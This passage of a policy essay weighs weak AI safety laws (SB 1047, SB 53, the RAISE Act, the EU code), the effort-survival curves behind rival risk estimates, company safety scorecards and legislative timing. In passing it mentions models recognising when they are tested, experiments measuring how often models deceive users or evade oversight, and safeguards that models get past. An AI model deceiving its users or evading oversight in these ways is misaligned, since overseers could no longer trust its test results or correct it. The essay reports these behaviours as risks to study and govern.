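### The case that the weakened texts cost too much

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that Congress should stop states from regulating the development of AI models. They were writing in June 2024, two months before the main amendments to SB 1047. They doubted that California, which had a $60 billion deficit and paid government salaries, could hire people able to oversee the technology. They also feared that states would pass conflicting laws. Their most basic objection was that California, home to most of the leading AI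 companies, would decide how much risk was acceptable for Americans who had no vote there.

They thought it was too early to make developers liable for what users did. When a car hits someone, a court can usually tell whether the brakes failed or the driver was looking at a phone, but nobody had comparable standards for AI models. They argued that if the law had required the first carmakers to meet reasonable safety standards without explaining what those were, there might have been no cars at all.

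Ball and Rozenshtein were more optimistic than the people most worried about AI, but they did not claim that the risk was small. They conceded that SB 1047 was "a good bet" for anyone convinced that catastrophe was a substantial near-term risk and that preventing it was worth the delay. But they argued that a state should not decide those questions.

Dean Ball still opposed the bill after the August amendments. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball (2024) wrote that policy should respond to known facts, and that the bill's supporters had not met the high burden of proof for such a large change. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law making computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines. He granted that the amended bill would be among the lightest responses if models became dangerous enough, but he did not think they were that dangerous yet.

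New York's legislature took up a similar bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The June 2025 version required large developers to write and follow a safety protocol, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million in penalties for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

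In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025) called these aims laudable but did not expect the law to achieve them. A large company might treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, while a small one might not survive it. An attorney general with few staff might prefer to pursue small companies, which have weaker legal teams. Judges with little training in AI would have to decide what counted as "reasonable protections", and later courts might follow their mistakes. There were also too few qualified auditors.

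Frazier expected companies to write ever longer reports that might amount to "accountability theatre". This is close to the charge of safety-washing, but he wanted a uniform federal approach, with more work on technical standards and safety research, rather than a stricter state law.

Trade associations made a narrower complaint about the EU code. In *AI Act* (2025), a statement released the day the final text appeared, CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, called the safety measures overly prescriptive, particularly the rules on external evaluation. It also claimed that the code went beyond the AI Act and put signatories at a disadvantage to companies that did not sign. Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties, so signatories are at a disadvantage only to the extent that the code does go beyond the Act. CCIA Europe did not discuss how large the risks were, so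 its statement does not show what burden it would have considered proportionate.

Of these critics, Frazier most clearly accepted the goal of preventing a catastrophe and objected to the means. Ball's view is more complicated. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He thought a model was unlikely to turn against humanity by itself, but he took the risk of misuse seriously.

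### Why a ratchet alarms them

Ball also expected a weak law to lead to a stronger one, but he counted this against SB 1047. He wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill was "clearly setting the stage for future regulation". His example was a yearly letter in which developers would have to tell the attorney general how their safety plans might fall short. He thought developers who let anyone download their models would in effect be admitting that such models were less secure, and that others would use the admission against them. A supporter of the bill could describe the same letter as useful evidence for the next round of rules.

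Zvi reports a related warning from Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen that regulators, once they exist, look for more things to regulate. If they are right, the rules may also tighten in ways that safety advocates did not want.

Ball's deeper worry was that early rules are hard to undo. He told 80,000 Hours that he began writing about AI policy partly to defend open-source models, because he feared that a few AI companies would end up with most of the power. Rules that made such models hard to release could make that outcome more likely. He admitted he might be wrong about open source, and gave this uncertainty as a reason to take only small steps for now.

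Some people who fear human extinction from AI share the worry about misdirected rules. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes the case through short fictional scenes. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work on an unrelated defect because outdated regulations require it. The scenes are illustrations rather than evidence, and they describe heavy regulation, not a disclosure law. They still show how someone could believe that AI risk must be reduced a great deal and yet oppose a rule meant to reduce it.

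### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes himself as sceptical of AI regulation in general. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, nevertheless argued that Ball, Rozenshtein and Frazier were making a systematic error. He thought their criticisms were not exactly wrong but could defeat any law, because every law contains some vague terms, every regulator has limited resources, and any fixed fine or compliance cost hurts a small company more than a large one.

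He also thought SB 1047 and RAISE handled these problems better than most bills. Both applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training, which excluded nearly all start-ups. Both let companies choose their own safeguards, ruled out lawsuits by private parties and limited the penalties. To reasonably reject them in favour of a better law, a critic would have to describe that law and give some reason to expect Congress to pass it. Salib considered the average AI bill "horrible", so he expected that any law Congress passed would be worse.

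The fear of a patchwork of state laws did not persuade him either. No state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with others. Later states might copy it, which would be easier than writing their own. If bad or conflicting laws spread, Congress could override them.

Salib saw little prospect of a federal safety law in the meantime. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no safety rules to replace them. Waiting for a different president would take at least four years, which Salib called "an eternity" in AI. Language models had gone from curiosities to elite programmers in about that time. He advised anyone worried about catastrophe to accept the bill on offer.

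Anthropic reasoned in much the same way about California's SB 53. It preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but endorsed the bill because AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

### What the objectors can answer

A critic can demand good evidence of the danger before accepting a law's drawbacks, even drawbacks that every law has. Salib's argument therefore works better against Frazier than against Ball's position in 2024. Frazier already accepted the aim and had to show that something better was coming, while Ball doubted that there was enough evidence for any such law.

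The general charge fits the industry's lobbying better. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that companies and trade groups complained about liability under SB 1047, then about paperwork and trade secrets when SB 53 dropped the liability provisions. A California Assembly analysis recorded that CCIA also opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, while Ball supported the bill.

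Ball and Rozenshtein had also answered Salib's point that Congress could override state laws later. Companies decide on AI investments years in advance, they wrote, so a bad law could do lasting damage before Congress acted. They thought a delay of even a few years could have "massive consequences" for American competitiveness. Both sides therefore rely on AI moving quickly, but Salib infers that a safety law can't wait, while Ball and Rozenshtein infer that a mistaken one would do too much harm.

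The patchwork has not appeared so far. New York adopted a version of RAISE that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), copies the text of SB 53, California's disclosure law, in many places. Salib was right that states might copy each other, but New York copied a disclosure law, so this is weaker evidence about what would have followed from SB 1047 or the version of RAISE he defended.

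Ball also met Salib's demand to describe a better law. *Making SB 1047 Illegal* records that he had earlier helped draft a federal bill to override state laws like SB 1047. His 2025 proposal, in *Be It Enacted*, added safety rules. Developers who spent enough on AI research would have to disclose how they tested for and reduced catastrophic risks, and developers of widely used models would have to publish how they intended those models to behave. In return, for three years states could not pass new laws on certain subjects, including disclosure by AI developers. By then Ball thought the evidence of danger from cyberattacks and synthetic biology justified modest action.

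He did not show that Congress would pass it, and wrote that his doubts about the politics had grown. The legal research institute LawAI also thought that attempts at a federal compromise would most likely fail. By July 2026, a year after Salib's essay, critics of state laws could point to a more serious proposal in Congress, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

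Ball's best answer is that, after the veto, California passed a law he could support. He told 80,000 Hours that the amendments to SB 1047 had reduced his opposition from stark to moderate. About a month after the amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering, which convinced him that AI would improve faster than he had assumed. He also reached a better understanding with the bill's supporters. He thought the wait for the new law had done little harm, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented.

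This shows that rejecting a bill does not always lead to a worse law or none. It is weaker evidence that waiting was safe. A rare disaster is unlikely in any given year, so one quiet year is compatible with a serious risk. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's yearly outside audits, and someone who valued those would disagree that little was lost.

Waiting for a law also doesn't guarantee that companies will be free of government control. In 2026 the White House intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had powerful hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no published threshold for doing so. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". This can hardly be an improvement for critics who disliked SB 1047 for its vague standards.

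### Good measures and scarce effort

Michael Dickens, by contrast, wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (8 June 2026), he asked what lighter rules could contribute in the meantime. He thought they could do little directly to stop a powerful AI from pursuing goals its developers did not intend, though they might occasionally catch a catastrophic problem in testing or ease competitive pressure.

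He saw more value in what weak rules might make possible. To enforce a ban, a government has to know who can build advanced AI, which requires monitoring developers or their hardware. Published tests and protected whistleblowers could make a frightening incident harder to hide, and such an incident might persuade governments to act. Weak laws might also make politicians more willing to pass strong ones, though he found the evidence for this inconclusive.

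His assessment of individual measures is mostly lukewarm:

| Measure | How it could help | Dickens's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Slow development abroad and reduce competitive pressure | American companies mostly compete with each other |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Inform later rules that could require a shutdown | Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them |
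| Published safety frameworks | Let outsiders press companies to improve | Companies will drop them when they become inconvenient |
| Whistleblower protection | Expose dangerous conduct | Small effect on the risk of extinction |
| Incident reporting | Show officials and the public the danger | The first revealing incident may come too late |
| Security against model theft | Stop competitors from copying a model | Rules strict enough to work would hardly be weak |

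Dickens largely agrees that published frameworks are safety-washing, and he adds that requiring companies to follow their frameworks might lead them to write weak ones. He still counts mandatory publication as a minor gain. He considered export controls close to a "free win", but a reader objected that they damaged international cooperation on AI. Such damage would be a particular problem for someone who wants an international ban.

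He also listed ways weak rules could do harm. They might reduce the appetite for stronger ones, as Eleveld and Jaisimha feared. They would slow useful technology somewhat, though he thought the reduction in risk easily justified this. They might get in the way of better rules that companies would write for themselves, though he doubted companies would write them. His most important concern was that time spent campaigning for a weak law can't be spent campaigning for a strong one.

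This concern depends on what kind of support someone gives. Dickens pointed out that SB 53 and RAISE were not competing with stronger bills. An organisation that spent most of its time on strict measures could publish a statement in favour of either without giving up much, and many did. The main danger was that people might be confused about why a group that wanted a global halt was supporting disclosure rules. He would still put additional effort into stronger regulation, but he called the arguments for this far from definitive and thought the choice might depend more on a person's position than on the merits in general.

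A measure can be good without being the best use of effort. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of campaigning raises the chance of a weak law by 10 percentage points, and the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by half a point. The month then reduces the expected risk by 0.05 points. If the same month raised the chance of an international ban by only 0.2 points, but the ban would cut the risk by 30 points, the expected reduction would be 0.06 points. The campaigner should then work on the ban and still sign a letter supporting the law. If the month raised the chance of the ban by only 0.1 points, the expected reduction would be 0.03 points, and the weak law would be the better project.

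People who argue over ratchets and safety-washing often treat whether a compromise reduces risk and whether safety advocates should work on it as one question. When Leahy and Alfour complained that RSPs gave worried people something milder to support, they were partly objecting to misdirected effort. They could be right about that even if RSPs reduce the risk. Christiano's reply that having an RSP is better than having none could also be right, but it would not show that safety advocates should spend their time promoting RSPs.

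Low-effort endorsements depend on other people doing the harder work of campaigning. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. If every organisation that liked the bill had only published a statement, few people would have answered that campaign.

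Endorsing a weak measure can also do more harm while the text can still be amended. When California's legislature was considering the August amendments to SB 1047, the weaker version was competing with the stronger July version, so supporting the amendments could have helped to remove provisions that might otherwise have survived. Once the legislature passed the final text, Newsom could only sign or veto it, and supporting it no longer reduced the July version's chances.

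## How much risk reduction is required

A campaigner choosing between a disclosure law and an international ban needs an estimate of how much risk each would remove. Two people who agree on everything the law does can still give very different estimates if they disagree about how safety effort affects the chance of surviving advanced AI. Safety effort here means anything that makes a catastrophe less likely, such as better tests, tighter security or a year's delay.

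Karnofsky holds a marginal view, which gives credit for every small reduction in risk. The threshold view gives almost no credit to measures below some high level of effort. The two views differ on how the chance of survival depends on effort.

### Three relations between effort and survival

The simplest relation between effort and risk is a straight line, where each unit of effort removes the same number of percentage points however high the risk was before. A measure that takes the risk from 50 percent to 47 would also take it from 95 to 92, and ten such measures would remove 30 points. The line can't continue indefinitely, since risk cannot fall below zero, but it is a fair approximation for small changes. A grader who assumes a straight line can value a weak measure without knowing what else companies or governments will do.

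The logistic relation uses odds. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so a 10 percent risk means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If *p* is the chance of survival and *E* is effort, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *E*,

where *a* sets the starting point and *b* is what each unit of effort adds. Plotted against effort, the chance of survival forms an S, which is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top.

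Suppose a measure adds 0.5 to the log-odds of survival, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Its effect on the risk depends heavily on where the risk starts:

| Risk before | Risk after | Fall in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.7 | 37% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 | 3% |

The measure lowers the risk by a similar number of percentage points whether the starting risk is 10 percent or 95 percent, but it removes over a third of the risk in the first case and about 3 percent in the second.

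Whether the measure is adequate also depends on how a grader states the requirement. If the risk has to fall by two percentage points, the measure passes from all three starting points. If the risk has to fall by a third, the measure passes only from 10 percent. A grader might instead set a ceiling on the remaining risk, as Campos wanted companies to do. If the ceiling is 1 percent, the measure fails from all three starting points. Getting below it would take five such measures from 10 percent, ten from 50 percent and sixteen from 95 percent.

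The 95 percent case is less hopeless than it looks in the table. A second measure of the same strength would remove 4.5 points, a third 6.6 and a sixth 12.3, and all six together would bring the risk down to about 49 percent. Because their effects add up in log-odds, the order makes no difference, and the first measure contributes as much to the final result as the last. A weak measure can therefore be almost worthless alone but valuable as one of several. Someone who starts with a risk this high has to consider whether other measures will follow.

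Under the threshold relation, catastrophe happens if effort stays below some level *T* and does not happen if effort reaches it. Nobody knows the level, so a grader can only assign probabilities to it. If current effort is *E* and a measure adds *d*, then

gain in the chance of survival = P(*E* < *T* ≤ *E* + *d*),

the probability that the threshold lies within the added effort. Suppose a grader thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units, and that developers currently make 10 units of effort. The risk is then 90 percent, and a measure that adds 5 units lowers it to 85. A grader who is sure that the threshold lies above 50 units would give the same measure no credit at all.

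A grader who believes in a threshold but spreads the probability evenly over its possible locations still gets a straight line. If the probability clusters around a middle value instead, the curve is S-shaped, and one particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the logistic relation. A grader who believes in a threshold can therefore justify dismissing weak measures only if they are also fairly confident that the threshold is far beyond what those measures add.

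Different dangers may also follow different curves. Filters that stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon reduce the risk a little with every attacker they block, which fits the marginal view. With a system much more capable than people, the risk of losing control could depend on a threshold, because a single failure might be enough. A grader who worries about both dangers would need a separate estimate for each, even for the same safety framework.

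### Yudkowsky's curve and Karnofsky's objection

Yudkowsky set out the logistic picture in November 2017 in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue about computer security. Amber has invested in a company that wants to build trading drones for countries with poor markets. She worries that the founder, Mr Topaz, isn't concerned enough about people tricking the drones into giving away money. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, arguing that even raising the project's chance of being secure from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable.

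Coral answers that nobody can assume hard work will raise the chance of success by ten percentage points. "The distances are measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points," she tells Amber. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1 and tactful advice makes success five times as likely, the odds against it fall to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success rises from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent, and both round to zero.

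But she adds that if a project had a 15 percent chance, looking for ways to raise it to 30 or 80 percent could make a lot of sense. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take such a project from 15 to about 47 percent. Her advice to give up on Mr Topaz depends on how low his chances are at the start.

Coral's reasons for putting his chances so low also count against partial measures. She doesn't think anyone can add security to a finished system, because every part an attacker can reach has to be robust. A careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. An outside adviser with little authority would have to win an argument over every precaution, so Coral wants experienced security professionals in charge from the beginning, including one of the founders. All this is plausible for software that handles money, but the dialogue only illustrates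 the curve and does not show that AI safety follows it.

Yudkowsky later applied the same measure to humanity's survival. According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he holds that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log-odds of survival, which people can best do by trying to die "with dignity". The reply accepts the premise and the aim for the sake of argument but calls the mindset demotivating.

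The measure in the table improves the log-odds by 0.5 whether the risk starts at 10 percent or 95 percent. People who expect to lose therefore have a reason to keep working, since several contributions might still add up. It also means that Yudkowsky's contempt for Anthropic's policy does not follow from the curve alone. He must also think the policy improved the log-odds very little. He has written that he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50 percent likely. The curve is steepest there, so extra effort reduces the risk by the most percentage points.

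Karnofsky rejected this picture in his February 2026 essay on Anthropic's revised policy. "I don’t model our situation via a 'logistic success curve'," he wrote. In that model, as he described it, companies either adopt "dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for today" or face almost certain disaster. He hoped RSPs would increase and improve safety efforts, including in small steps.

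His description fits only the bottom of the curve. If the relation is logistic, one modest measure removes 12 percentage points from a starting risk of 50 percent and over a third of a starting risk of 10 percent, which supports his approach in both cases. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about the curve's shape and still reach opposite conclusions because they start from different levels of risk.

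The shape of the curve matters more for Karnofsky's rule of seeking the most risk reduction per unit of business pain. The rule works well if the curve is a straight line. On the lower part of a logistic curve, each of the first few measures seems to achieve little for the pain it causes, so a company that followed the rule strictly might never reach the part where further measures achieve more.

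### The tenfold reduction

Christiano estimated in 2023 that very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, which is one of the few numerical estimates of what they could achieve. He expected clearer signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead companies either to manage the risk or to pause. He worried mainly about whether companies would adopt good policies and carry them out.

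A commenter called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that the outcome depended largely on how difficult alignment turned out to be, and that the effort needed was unlikely to fall within the range people would make in fairly normal circumstances. The commenter added that even tests that worked almost perfectly would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most. This argument expresses the threshold relation. If the effort needed is probably either less than developers will make anyway or far more, a policy that adds a moderate amount will rarely make the difference.

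Christiano replied that if alignment proved extremely hard, very good RSPs would require a much longer pause. He also doubted that circumstances would stay normal once a $10 trillion industry had stopped for years over safety concerns. He thought high effort in such a world might be about a thousand times greater than low effort. Even if researchers could not solve the problem, he saw perhaps a 50 percent chance of holding off AI development for many years, long enough for other technologies or institutions to change the situation.

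The commenter at first doubted that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove much more than 5 percent of the risk. After more thought, they raised this to perhaps 20 percent. They had partly confused the question with whether people worried about AI catastrophe could make a large difference to it at all. They still considered this the main disagreement and asked whether anyone had studied how likely different levels of alignment difficulty were.

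Christiano acknowledged a limit on his estimate. He was sympathetic to the idea that more than 10 percent of the risk came from situations where developers would have to build AI in a fundamentally different way. If policies could do nothing about that share, they could not reduce the total risk tenfold. But he thought well-implemented RSPs might make some dangerous kinds of AI impractical, forcing developers to look for alternatives.

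The two also meant different things by "very good". The commenter took it to mean roughly the 95th percentile of the RSPs that people could realistically hope for. Christiano assumed political will closer to what a global moratorium would require, though he thought very good RSPs would need significantly less. The international regulation he assumed included export controls on countries that refused to take part.

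He thought the standards only had to catch more than 90 percent of unsafe systems, and that the tests did not have to sort systems reliably into safe and unsafe. If the standards caught exactly 90 percent, and developers prevented every catastrophe they had been warned about, a tenth of the original risk would remain. The commenter thought 90 percent was too low and pointed out that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause.

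Another participant argued that national and international rules can have very large effects, and suggested nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety as examples. They cited a Wikipedia figure that the rate of fatal workplace accidents was about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States, but said they did not know why. This partly persuaded the commenter, who crossed out a remark about how rarely policies have such large effects and raised their estimate of the reduction from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold. The commenter still thought that AI differed from these examples because aligning superhuman systems might be enormously difficult.

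The remaining gap was large. Starting from a risk of 60 percent, a 1.25-fold reduction leaves 48 percent and a tenfold reduction leaves 6 percent. The 1.25-fold reduction adds just under 0.5 to the log-odds of survival, about as much as the measure in the table. The tenfold reduction adds about 3.2.

The commenter had used the 60 percent figure in a separate forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, would lower the risk from about 60 to about 50 percent. In March 2026 they added a note saying they no longer agreed with that forecast. They gave no new number, so it is unclear whether they had come to expect more or less from a treaty. The note did not mention the 1.25-fold estimate for RSPs.

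The commenter expected little from RSPs but did not require much either. They wrote that removing about 5 percent of the risk would be a "huge deal", at or above the 80th percentile of the outcomes that people working on AI risk could expect from their efforts. If the starting risk were 60 percent, this would lower it by three percentage points. A grader who insisted on a remaining risk below 10 percent would reject the policy the commenter expected and accept the one Christiano described.

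### What the scorecards grade

Published scorecards of AI companies might seem to offer a way around these disagreements. One of the best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and answers from the five companies that returned a survey. The index therefore predates the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

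Each expert gave letter grades only in the areas they knew well. The grading scales described absolute standards, so the panel did not have to give a high grade to the best company. The institute let the experts decide how to weigh the indicators within each area. It then averaged the experts' grades for each area, and averaged the six area grades to get the overall score.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
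|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, uses a more mechanical method and grades only the published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who include Campos and Papadatos, assessed 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The four areas they scored, which follow Campos's earlier complaint about what RSPs left out, are identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The Future of Life Institute borrows this structure and some of SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel decides the grades.

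The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) shows how the weighted scoring works. Anthropic received 50 percent for covering the risks already described in the literature and 10 percent for justifying the ones it left out. The two criteria had equal weight, so the company got 30 percent for its treatment of known risks. For open-ended searches for unknown risks, OpenAI scored 3 percent and the other four companies scored zero. For risk identification as a whole, Meta scored highest with 33 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 28 and OpenAI with 27.

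In SaferAI's overall ratings for 2025, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". It updated its ratings in July 2026.

Anthropic led both scorecards, but a ranking would not have shown how far it was from the standard. A company's rank can also change even if its own practice does not. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta came sixth with a score of 1.10, just behind Z.ai with 1.12 and xAI with 1.17. By July 2026 Meta had risen to fourth with a score of 1.32, but it would have finished fourth even with its old score, because Z.ai and xAI had both fallen below 0.9.

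Rankings still have a use. The Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' practices comparable so that companies raise their standards to protect their reputations, and a company may care more about beating a rival than about moving from a D to a D+. Karnofsky similarly hopes that companies will compete over the quality of their Risk Reports. But if every company weakens its commitments at the same time, the ranking may not change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

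An absolute standard should reveal such a retreat, but the Future of Life Institute's did so only partly. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though the company had dropped its pause commitment in between. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse that decision, and reported that reviewers thought retreats by several companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade may have risen because the panel valued other parts of the new policy, such as its commitments to third-party audits. A new member had also joined the panel, but outsiders can't tell how much this affected the result because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

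Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. A finer scale would not make the underlying evidence more reliable. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to take official claims as true.

The institute's overall score also assumes that strength in one area can offset weakness in another. It averages the six areas, so an extra point for information sharing counts as much as an extra point for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. This suits the marginal view. Someone with a threshold view might look only at a company's lowest grade, since good disclosure cannot make up for having no way to control a dangerous system. By that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would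 tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six companies would fail.

Some indicators already depend on how much safety a grader thinks is required. One is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A grader who thinks such a ban is unnecessary would not mark a company down for not endorsing the statement.

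Both scorecards can show that one framework is more complete than another, or that a framework has improved, but neither measures how much risk remains. A score of 35 percent from SaferAI does not mean that a company has removed 35 percent of the risk, and a company could meet every criterion and still lack a working method for aligning a superhuman system. To judge whether a framework is adequate, a grader still needs a starting risk, a curve and a requirement.

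### Evidence that could change a grader's curve

The most direct evidence would come from experiments on alignment itself. Researchers could train similar models with different amounts of safety work and measure how often each one deceives its users or evades oversight. If bad behaviour fell steadily as safety work increased, this would support the marginal view. If it hardly changed until researchers introduced a particular method, the threshold view would look stronger.

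Such results would persuade someone like Yudkowsky only if the pattern held as models became more capable, because he expects methods that work on weaker systems to fail on stronger ones. Researchers would also have to rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test.

The record of other industries is easier to study but less relevant. Examples from nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety only slightly changed the view of the commenter in the exchange with Christiano, which seems about right. A rule that prevents some workplace deaths every year fits a straight line, and regulators can improve it after each accident, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that nobody survives. Industries in which a single failure can kill thousands are a better comparison for AI, but they have had too few disasters to show the shape of the curve clearly.

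Reports of AI incidents could fill part of this gap, especially if they described which safeguards failed and which one stopped the harm. If separate, imperfect safeguards repeatedly stopped harms that others had failed to stop, graders would have reason to give partial measures more credit. Adding another safeguard of the same kind would be worth little, though, if models kept getting past all of them in the same way. So even a grader who expects SB 53 and the EU code to prevent almost nothing could value the incident reports they require.

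A grader's verdict can also change if their risk estimate moves along the same curve. If they lowered it from 95 to 50 percent, the measure in the table would remove four times as many percentage points as before. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, different leadership, including security experts with real authority from the start, would justify such a change. Christiano's estimate depends most on the political will behind an RSP. If the United States and China agreed on enforceable conditions for a pause, a critic could no longer assume that developers would make only a normal effort.

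Evidence could move Karnofsky towards the threshold view as well. His best example of success, Anthropic's filters, mainly concerns misuse by novices. If nearly all the remaining risk turned out to come from losing control of AI systems, and the practices RSPs encouraged had hardly improved anyone's ability to prevent this, many small successes against misuse would do little to reduce the total risk.

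## How much time remains

Weak measures can add up, but only if there is time for more to follow. Critics of a compromise often argue that AI will become dangerous before anyone can tighten a weak rule. Supporters answer that there is no time to wait for a better one, as Salib did when he defended New York's bill. A short deadline supports both arguments, because it leaves fewer chances to tighten a weak law or pass a strong one.

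### A model of legislative rounds

Suppose a legislature can change its AI law once a year. If a weak law is in force, legislators have a 30 percent chance each year of strengthening it. If there is no law, they have a 10 percent chance each year of passing a strong one. Both figures are invented. With a chance *q* in each of *n* rounds, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Rounds | Weak law strengthened at least once | Strong law passed from nothing |
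|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |

If the time remaining falls from five years to one, the chance of strengthening the weak law drops to a little over a third of what it was, and the chance of passing the strong one drops to about a quarter. So a shortage of time is a better reason to doubt holding out for a strong law than to reject a weak one that would need strengthening later.

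But the two outcomes may not be equally good. Legislators might add only audits to a disclosure law, while a strong law might let a regulator stop a dangerous model. A grader with a threshold view could reasonably prefer a 10 percent chance of the strong law to a 30 percent chance of the disclosure law with audits.

The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, so a defeat one year doesn't change the odds the next. In practice, a defeat is evidence that the opposition is strong. Suppose a grader thinks the yearly chance of a strong law is equally likely to be 20 percent or zero. The first-year chance is still 10 percent, but the five-year chance falls from 41 percent to 34 percent. The calculation also assumes that the chances stay constant, although an election or an accident could change them suddenly.

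A weak law might also make a strong one less likely, an effect known as crowding out. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a strong law from 10 to 5 percent. The chance of getting a strong law within one year then drops by 5 percentage points, and the chance within five years drops by 18, from 41 to 23 percent.

Whether that makes the weak law a bad compromise depends on how much risk each law would remove. Suppose that reductions in risk add up, and that the weak law removes one percentage point at once and its first strengthening removes four more. Over one year, the weak law and any strengthening remove 2.2 points on average, so the weak law does more harm than good by crowding out the strong law only if the strong law would have removed more than 44 points. Over five years, the average rises to 4.3 points, but the threshold falls to about 24. Crowding out is therefore a stronger objection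 for people who expect to have plenty of time, which is a problem for critics who raise it but expect danger soon.

### How long real rules took

A law can pass in time and still take effect too late. The table gives the number of months from each measure's introduction. The last column shows when an audit or fine first became possible, or would have.

| Measure | Introduced | Adopted | In effect | First possible audit or fine |
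|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | February 2024 | Vetoed after 8 | 11 (planned) | 23 (planned audits) |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | 9 | 12 | 12 (fines) |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | 9 | 22 | 22 (fines) |
| EU code of practice | November 2024 (first draft) | 8 | 9 | 21 (fines under the AI Act) |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 38 | 51 | 63 (fines) |

The figure for the AI Act is somewhat unfair, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The duties began to apply 32 months after that release, and fines became possible after 44. Even by that count, the EU took almost three years to do what California did in about one.

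How quickly California can pass a law depends on its legislative calendar. The legislature usually finishes in September, and most new laws take effect the following January. A bill that misses one session has to wait for the next, so being a few weeks late can delay a law by a year.

Regulators can act much faster if they already have the necessary powers. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, under existing privacy law. A weak law is therefore more useful if it leaves some decisions to a regulator. The European Commission needs no new vote to use its powers under the AI Act. SB 53 gives California's attorney general much less discretion, so the legislature would have to make most improvements itself.

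Company policies are not necessarily quicker to write than laws. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took about a year, as long as SB 53. Companies can act quickly when they want to, and they paused some of their work within weeks of the incidents in the summer of 2026, but rewriting the rules for the next incident takes longer.

### The forecasts in late 2026

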